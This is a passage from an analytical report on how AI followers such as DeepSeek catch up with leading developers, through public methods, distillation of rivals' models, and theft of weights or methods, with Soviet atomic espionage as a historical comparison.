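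Both methods are public, so what a smaller developer lacks is the compute to get the full benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. C then rises with the square of T, so a tenfold gap in T produces a hundredfold gap in C.

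Gundlach and colleagues note that a method of this kind may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer without much compute could easily miss it. But once the leader has run the large experiment and published the result, or released a product that reveals it, other developers know the method is worth scaling up.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to today's largest models. The networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The 2024 study found a negligible effect of this kind in its own data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that progress has favoured large budgets but suggests that this may be because researchers designed methods to suit growing budgets. If so, developers who are short of chips might find methods that suit small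 budgets, as DeepSeek has tried to do. Better data may also help them. It produced most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment, and they suspect that careful data selection matters more for small models than for large ones. On balance, the evidence suggests that public methods have helped the leader more than the follower, but it does not show by how much.

### How long methods stay secret

The leading companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI reports signs that Alibaba and Meta have also become less willing to release model weights, although Baidu became more willing after DeepSeek's success with open models.

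Companies also delay releasing finished models. The models behind the main chatbots spend months in internal use first, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Some of that time goes on safety testing, but a company whose model can do its researchers' work also has a reason not to sell it to competitors. While a model is internal, outsiders cannot study what it does and may not know it exists.

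The best evidence on how long secrets last is anecdotal. Buck's post *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, collects several cases. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, so a method can be secret from the public but already known to rivals. Buck guesses that working inside a leading company is now about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This guess is about information useful for AI safety, and Buck often talks to the companies' staff, so an engineer in China may well have to wait longer.

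The formula for the lag can include such a delay. If the follower gets every improvement in efficiency d years late, then

L = (ln r + d ln g) / ln(gk)

With the same tenfold gap in compute, a delay of 2.5 months adds one or two months to the lag, and a delay of ten months adds about four to six. The lag grows by less than the delay because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime. If no amount of compute could replace a breakthrough, the follower would have to wait until it learned the method or found it independently.

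Competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after training them. Buck expects this to change if one company gets well ahead, since it would then be under less pressure. A government might keep secrets for even longer. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. British intelligence discovered it first and kept it secret, but academics found it independently years later. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a good enough AI could rediscover technical secrets in the same way, without help from spies.

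## What does a follower gain by training on the leader's outputs?

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model by distilling it, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI. The dispute between the United States and China is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

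### How a student learns from a teacher

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large network gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". The probabilities therefore carry information about which things resemble each other, which is missing from the correct label.

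Probabilities close to zero have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues first made them larger. A network gives each answer i a score, z_i, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student can learn from all three. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

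Loss = w·T²·H(p, q) + (1 − w)·H(y, q₁)

H is cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The first term compares p, the teacher's softened probabilities, with q, the student's probabilities at the same temperature. The second compares y, the correct answer, with q₁, the student's probabilities at the normal temperature. A higher temperature weakens the first term, so the factor T² keeps the two in proportion. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much less weight on the second term.

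"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another test, the small network learned from the large one using examples with every 3 removed. After a correction for its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

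A language model assigns a probability to every token (word or part of a word) that could come next. An outside company can't train its own model to match the probabilities from the leader's model, because developers don't provide them to customers. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, makes this point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) and says that what people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic data.

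*SODA* (2026) describes the usual method as collecting the teacher's responses to many prompts and training the student to make those responses more likely. Each response shows only the token chosen at each step, not how likely the alternatives were, so the student learns less from it than it would from the full probabilities.

A response that includes the teacher's reasoning is much more useful for training than a bare answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model with 3 billion weights on outputs from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the model scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone and 52–55% after training on worked solutions. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, the scores were 11% and 12–16%. The model scored about 1% on each test before training, so some of the gain may have come from learning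 to present answers in the expected form. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

Hiding the reasoning does not protect every skill. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) taught student models to carry out long tasks by training them only on a teacher's actions. The students could already reason well about single problems but lacked the ability to keep going through many steps.

A follower can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. Imitation works less well on long tasks because the student makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, which lead it into situations that the examples never covered. In "on-policy" distillation, the student learns from feedback on its own attempts. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how a developer can derive this feedback from the teacher's text alone. Grading transfers the teacher's judgement of what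 a good answer looks like, but it only helps if some of the student's attempts are already better than others.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the two approaches using a student model that could consult a stronger model during training but not during the test. The student completed 59.8% of tasks after training on its own attempts and 55.4% after imitating the consulted responses. It completed only 47.5% when it consulted the stronger model without the distillation step. A follower therefore cannot absorb a skill just by using the leader's model heavily.

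### The DeepSeek-R1 comparison

The best-known controlled test is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, such as a correct answer. Both methods started from the same open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and gave another more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science.

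| Test | Trained on R1's outputs | Reinforcement learning only | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored higher than the other copy on every test. It closed 78% of the gap between the other copy and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowing science. Distillation also took little compute, since Epoch AI estimates that the examples came to about 4 billion tokens, which is tiny for training a language model.

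DeepSeek did not train the distilled student further with reinforcement learning, though its researchers expected that to help a good deal. But they owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning, which a foreign competitor often cannot get. They concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

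The same paper reports that DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without a reasoning teacher. It used reinforcement learning alone, starting from its own much larger base model, and the score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because the base model might already have seen another company's reasoning in its training data, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained in the ordinary way. Distillation appears to be a shortcut to reasoning but not the only way to get it, at least for a developer that can afford a large base model.

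### How close students get

Smaller students usually fall further behind their teachers. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME, while the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

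A better teacher does not always produce a better student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that larger students learned well from a large teacher, while the smallest often did better with a small one. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion weights often produced worse students than one with 32 billion, and students also tended to learn less from an unfamiliar family of models. This makes the leader's newest model less important to a follower. But the students in these experiments were far smaller than Chinese companies' flagship models, which may have less trouble following a strong teacher's reasoning.

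A student can sometimes beat its teacher. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) first trained a student to imitate a teacher, then trained it on situations it reached by itself. The student finished 4.7 points above the teacher, though it still called on the teacher for part of the work, with a little under half as many requests as before. Lambert gives the commercial example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation inside the company.

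In the contest between companies, distillation matters mainly for how much compute it saves. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a follower approach the leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. In the R1 experiment, the apparent saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond but more than a hundredfold on MATH.

The formula for a follower's lag can include this saving. If distillation makes the follower's compute worth m times as much, then

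L = ln(r/m) / ln(gk)

In the earlier example of a tenfold gap in compute, the lag was between seven and 11 months. A threefold saving (m = 3) roughly halves it, to between four and six months.

### The 2026 accusations

American companies had complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025, but the first detailed figures came on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The main targets were programming, software tool use, and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

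Anthropic published much larger figures in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which named seven Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning |
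| Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, grading of training data |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Programming sessions |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic gave no counts for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. It also accused Zhipu of targeting the cyber capabilities of another American company's best model. It had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

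On 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI accused six developers of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Their list left out Xiaomi and SenseTime and added StepFun. The agencies said that the companies had targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They made stronger claims than Anthropic about the benefits, calling distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and saying that it significantly shortened development.

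The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, followed in October with *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It reports at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies through about 49,000 accounts. This figure is lower than Anthropic's September total because it comes from Anthropic's disclosures in February and June. It is therefore not an independent count, and SCSP acknowledges that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's numbers.

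### How much did it help?

The large number of exchanges proves that these companies wanted Claude's outputs, but it doesn't measure how much those outputs improved their models. Lambert tried to estimate the improvement from the February figures. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, was trained on about 20 billion at the stage where a model learns from example answers. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training but was not a crucial factor in the companies' abilities.

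The September figures weaken the part of this argument that rests on volume. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for it in February. Under Lambert's assumption, the 190 million exchanges come to between 2 and 5 trillion tokens, or at least 95 times the Olmo 3 data.

Only some of those tokens would have been useful for training. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. In a long programming session, each exchange may also repeat most of the one before. Quantity is also a poor guide to the gain from training, since 800,000 good examples were enough for a large gain in the R1 experiment. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges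 than these companies collected, though it gives no scores.

Other researchers doubt the agencies' claim because of where distillation comes in training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a teacher's answers mostly help a model get started on a new kind of problem. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which requires good practice problems and reliable ways to check the answers. R1-Zero shows that a developer can do without the teacher's answers, though less efficiently. American companies get similar material by paying experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same at home. The essay concludes that losing access to American models would not massively hamper them. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so its researcher has a stake in the question.

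Lambert has since argued similarly, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that distillation is becoming less important as companies do more reinforcement learning. It helps most when a follower enters a field where the leader is far ahead, such as research-level physics. Kevin Xu, a commentator who has visited Chinese laboratories, writes in Interconnected that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that large companies with their own data would suffer less than independent ones. But Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, made by far the most use of Claude, presumably because it found this cheaper or better than the alternatives.

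The agencies' account also has some problems with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but both came out months after DeepSeek first released those models, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected it. The agencies may have evidence they did not publish.

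The timing of China's progress does not clearly support them either. SCSP reproduces a chart of Epoch AI's capability index on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the period covered by the agencies' accusations, and the gap widened during it. Distillation may have kept the gap from widening further, and SCSP accepts that such data cannot separate distillation's effect from that of Chinese engineering.

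The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues the opposite. It found that Chinese research papers document a deliberate effort to distil the reasoning of leading models, much of it by researchers with ties to the military or the defence industry. This is good evidence of intent, but even a deliberate effort may account for only part of a model's ability.

Outsiders cannot settle this question by examining the finished models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tested R1 and two other open-weight models for signs of distillation, and calls its results preliminary. Its method assumes that a model imitates a single teacher in the last stage of training, but a real developer may use several teachers and then apply reinforcement learning. A convincing test would require training the same flagship model with and without Claude's outputs, which only the companies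 that have the data could do.

China's replies have done little to clarify the facts. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. The Commerce Ministry, answering for the industry, called the September accusations groundless and said that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. It also described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates the ministry's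 first direct reply about Kimi K3, in which it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

The one substantive argument from China's Ministry of Commerce is that Chinese companies release their models very soon after comparable American ones, and that some are ahead in certain respects. This is a fair objection to the claim that a particular model was copied from a particular rival, and it is consistent with Lambert's point about Kimi K3. It does not rule out distillation from earlier American models.

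Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, since the companies it accuses compete with it, often at lower prices. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses distillation to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. If Chinese progress depends on American models, that progress is not evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic is well placed to count requests to its own service, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, so it is unlikely to have invented the campaigns. Its interests are a better reason to doubt its claims about the campaigns' effect, which it cannot observe directly.

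Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a lot of money and some months of work, particularly on programming and long tasks. It is the "core" of their strategy only in the sense that they rely on it heavily. The evidence does not show that they couldn't make progress without it.

### Why distillation alone tends to leave a follower behind

A follower that relies on distillation needs to keep its access to the leader's models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower that lost access could still use the answers it had already collected and learn from open-weight models or other followers, but it would no longer have a teacher that improved whenever the leader did.

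A follower that trains on the leader's outputs also has to wait for the leader to release each model. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months, and the follower then needs two months to collect outputs and train on them. Even if distillation works perfectly, the follower gets an equal model at least five months after the leader does.

A follower rarely overtakes the leader by imitation alone. To do so, it has to add its own reinforcement learning, and Lambert notes that most of the compute for this goes to generating attempts by the model being trained, which another company's model cannot supply. Distillation is therefore a partial substitute for compute. It can bring a follower close to the leader cheaply, but the follower needs its own chips and research to go further.

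For a state that fears the leader's future power, whether the leader releases its models matters most. The AI that would alarm such a state is the kind the leader might keep for itself or its armed forces, and outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot use. The chance of catching up by distillation, λ, therefore depends partly on whether the leader keeps selling access. It could drop sharply just as the lead became most dangerous, and a government that foresaw this would take less comfort from how well distillation works today.

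## What would stealing a model or its secrets gain?

Unlike distillation, theft can reach models that the leader keeps to itself. A thief might take a model's weights, which give a follower one finished model immediately, or the methods, code and research plans behind it, which help the follower build later models.

### Weights and methods as targets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief with a model's weights can adapt the model by further training as well as run it, and can benefit from it without doing any research. The thief could distil the model more thoroughly than a customer can, because whoever runs a model can see its full reasoning and the probability it gives to every possible next token. The weights may also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

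A stolen model loses value as the leader develops better ones. Suppose a follower is nine months behind and steals the leader's newest model. The gap closes, then widens by a month every month. After nine months, the follower's own research would have produced an equally good model. To stay close, the follower would have to keep stealing. A theft every six months would leave it three months behind on average, and six months behind just before each theft. In the earlier worked example, λ was the chance of drawing level for good, so a government that expects to get away with only one theft should not count on as much relief as that example shows.

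Stolen methods can stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Other methods are valuable for only a few weeks before competitors find them independently. A thief also needs compute, data and skilled engineers to use a method, and Chinese developers clearly have the engineers. A thief without these resources could sell the secret to somebody better equipped.

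In the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, learning of each new method ten months late added about four to six months to the lag. A well-placed spy could remove those months, but the other seven to eleven come from the shortage of compute.

Records of the leader's experiments, including the failures, might save more. Developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI could skip some of their own experiments if they knew how the leader's had turned out. A follower that spent two-thirds of its compute on experiments, and could skip them all, would have three times as much for training, which would cut its lag to between four and six months. This is an upper limit on the gain, since no theft is likely to be so complete.

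| | Distillation | Stolen weights | Stolen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time before the follower benefits** | Weeks or months | Almost none | Months, because it must train a new model |
| **What it gets** | Part of the ability of a model it can use | All of one model, released or not | Help with every later model |
| **How long the benefit lasts** | New gains stop when access ends | Until it could have built an equal model | Until others find the method or something replaces it |
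| **Risk of discovery** | High | Uncertain | Often low |

Distillation is easy to notice because every request goes through the leader's service. Copying a large file of weights may set off an alarm, but if it doesn't and the thief runs the model in private, outsiders have little evidence of the theft. Some methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation, which may leave no trace.

### Who could steal a leading model?

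The usual framework for judging how well a company protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues described 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines the levels as follows:

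| Security level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the strongest cyber powers |

A state that expected a rival's AI to end its standing as a great power would presumably make theft a top priority, so only SL5 would offer much protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such an operation might involve the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

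Leading laboratories do not publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk put online by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic has at least described which attackers it tries to stop. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model under its stricter "ASL-3" standard. The standard covers criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. An outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), criticises Anthropic for indicating only vaguely how much security it needs and setting no measurable threshold.

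Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that ASL-3 did not cover states using novel attacks, or insiders who could access systems that process the weights. It said that defending against them would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This suggests that Anthropic was then below SL4 on RAND's scale, and perhaps short of SL3, which includes protection against insiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommends SL4 for the whole industry.

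Anthropic's admission is consistent with Wildeford and Delaney's judgement that China very likely could take the company's weights. It does not prove that China could, since a company may stop some attacks it does not promise to stop.

SL5 is some way off. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that includes security staff from leading laboratories and wants the industry to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They say companies have to start years ahead because they need special buildings and better-protected chips. Their draft also requires companies to keep their most sensitive models on networks with no connection to the outside world. Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It also considered it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of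 top research teams, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027. If both timetables are right, a determined state could still be able to steal extremely valuable models for a year or two.

Attackers are also getting stronger. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-backed hackers had over individuals. Defenders can use AI too, so this does not show which side will gain more.

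Methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and use them in code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human spying and weaknesses in how companies manage their staff as serious risks even when the attacker is an amateur. Their report suggests that many AI companies may already meet its two lowest levels for protecting methods. The highest level would require companies to ban remote work on the most sensitive methods, restrict researchers' travel, and possibly house staff on site. Experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth the lost productivity. A company may therefore be able to secure its weights against a foreign state long before it can secure its methods, which would give spies more reason to target the methods.

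### Known cases

There appears to be no publicly known theft of the weights of a leading company's best model. The closest case may be Meta's first Llama model, which somebody posted online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, but it was not the most capable model of its time. In the spring of 2026, contractors got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and used it for about two weeks. They did not take its weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

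The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief would want to keep it secret and the victim might not know. The distillation campaigns are slightly better evidence, because companies that held Claude's weights would have had much less need to send millions of requests through fraudulent accounts. But an intelligence service might have the weights and refuse to share them with commercial developers, for fear that a public product would reveal the theft.

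Thefts of other AI secrets are on record. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's designs from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems that held its models.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department does not list any model weights among the stolen material. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company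 and founded another, Zhisuan.

Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. He had reason to exaggerate, but his pitch rested on the reasonable point that stolen documents are worth much more to a company with someone who understands them.

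In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

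On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

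Ding's case is a worrying sign for security, because a disorganised employee copied a leading company's secrets for about a year. It is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to a frightening American lead, since the court found that Ding acted mainly to help himself and his company.

Secrets can also get out by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

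### Soviet atomic espionage

The best-documented precedent for a state using theft to catch up with a rival is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist working at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. Ted Hall, another physicist, independently passed on the same design. Other spies supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of enriched uranium. Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were spies, but together they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

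The Soviet Union also learned a lot from public sources. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the atomic bomb. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a list of the problems they had to solve, and spies filled some of the gaps.

Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks it may have saved no time at all, because Soviet scientists feared disinformation and laboriously checked everything they received. Holloway's figure is an informed guess, but it seems more plausible because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

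The Soviet Union had the design before the first American test but still needed another four years to build the bomb, because it lacked uranium and the industry to process it. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, so the Soviet Union had to find its own and then build reactors and chemical plants to turn it into plutonium. Its first reactor for producing plutonium did not start until June 1948. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought that about 100 tons of uranium oxide that Soviet teams found in Germany saved roughly a year. That is between a third and a half of the time Holloway estimates all the spying saved.

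Stolen information did ease the Soviet Union's shortage of good uranium ore. A simpler type of bomb needed highly enriched uranium, which would have been slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to make than plutonium. The stolen plutonium design let it get more out of the ore it had. Stealing more efficient methods could likewise help a follower in AI do more with the compute it has.

Unlike a bomb design, model weights are a finished product. A thief with enough chips could run the model straight away and see how good it was. The Soviet scientists could not be sure of their design until they had built a bomb, and some believed they would be shot if it failed. They had some reassurance because two spies had supplied the same design.

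Gordin does accept that spying reduced Soviet uncertainty. In the earlier worked example, uncertainty about the speed of catching up strengthened the motive to attack. Espionage can therefore weaken a lagging state's motive to attack even if it saves little time, provided that what the spies find is encouraging.

A state that feels safer may also take more risks elsewhere. Stalin at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the United States. If Holloway is right about how much time the spies saved, the Korean War might have started later without them, or not at all.

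### Would a state steal instead of attacking?

The Soviet case is poor evidence that a lagging state would rather steal than attack, because Stalin did not have the choice. The Soviet Union had no bomber that could reach the American plants, and it was an ally of the United States and Britain for most of the time its spies were at work. Fuchs began passing on secrets in 1941, while he was part of the British bomb programme. The episode does show that a state will steal an important technology when it can, even from its allies.

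China does have that choice, at least for cyberattacks and other limited sabotage. It might also find willing thieves more easily than the Soviet Union did. Most of the atomic spies acted out of ideology and risked long prison sentences or execution. Fuchs received 14 years. An engineer who steals from a private company today may do it for money and, like Ding, receive a much lighter sentence.

Theft can damage diplomacy, however. The 1946 exposure of Alan Nunn May, who had spied on the Canadian nuclear project, may have made it harder to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. A lagging state that wants the leader to promise restraint or share its technology could ruin its chances if the leader catches it stealing.

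A successful spying operation also gives a state a reason to avoid sabotage. Hackers who can copy a company's models unnoticed may be useful for years, but an attack would probably reveal their presence and might destroy the next model they hoped to copy. The state would have less to lose from sabotage if the company were about to shut its hackers out, or if the leader seemed close to a permanent lead.

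## How quickly did DeepSeek catch up, and how large is the gap now?

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is the best-known case of a follower catching up. In January 2025 it released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's newest reasoning model. It relied largely on public methods and its own research, although American companies accuse it of also distilling their models.

### From o1 to R1

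OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model online by 20 November. On 26 December it released V3, a non-reasoning language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason. R1 came out a little over four months after the preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full model.

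DeepSeek published these scores for its own models and OpenAI's. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was OpenAI's main conventional model.

| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
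| SimpleQA (recalling obscure facts) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

About seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3 beat it on three of the four tests. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and software, but it scored four points lower on science and answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason but adds little knowledge.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

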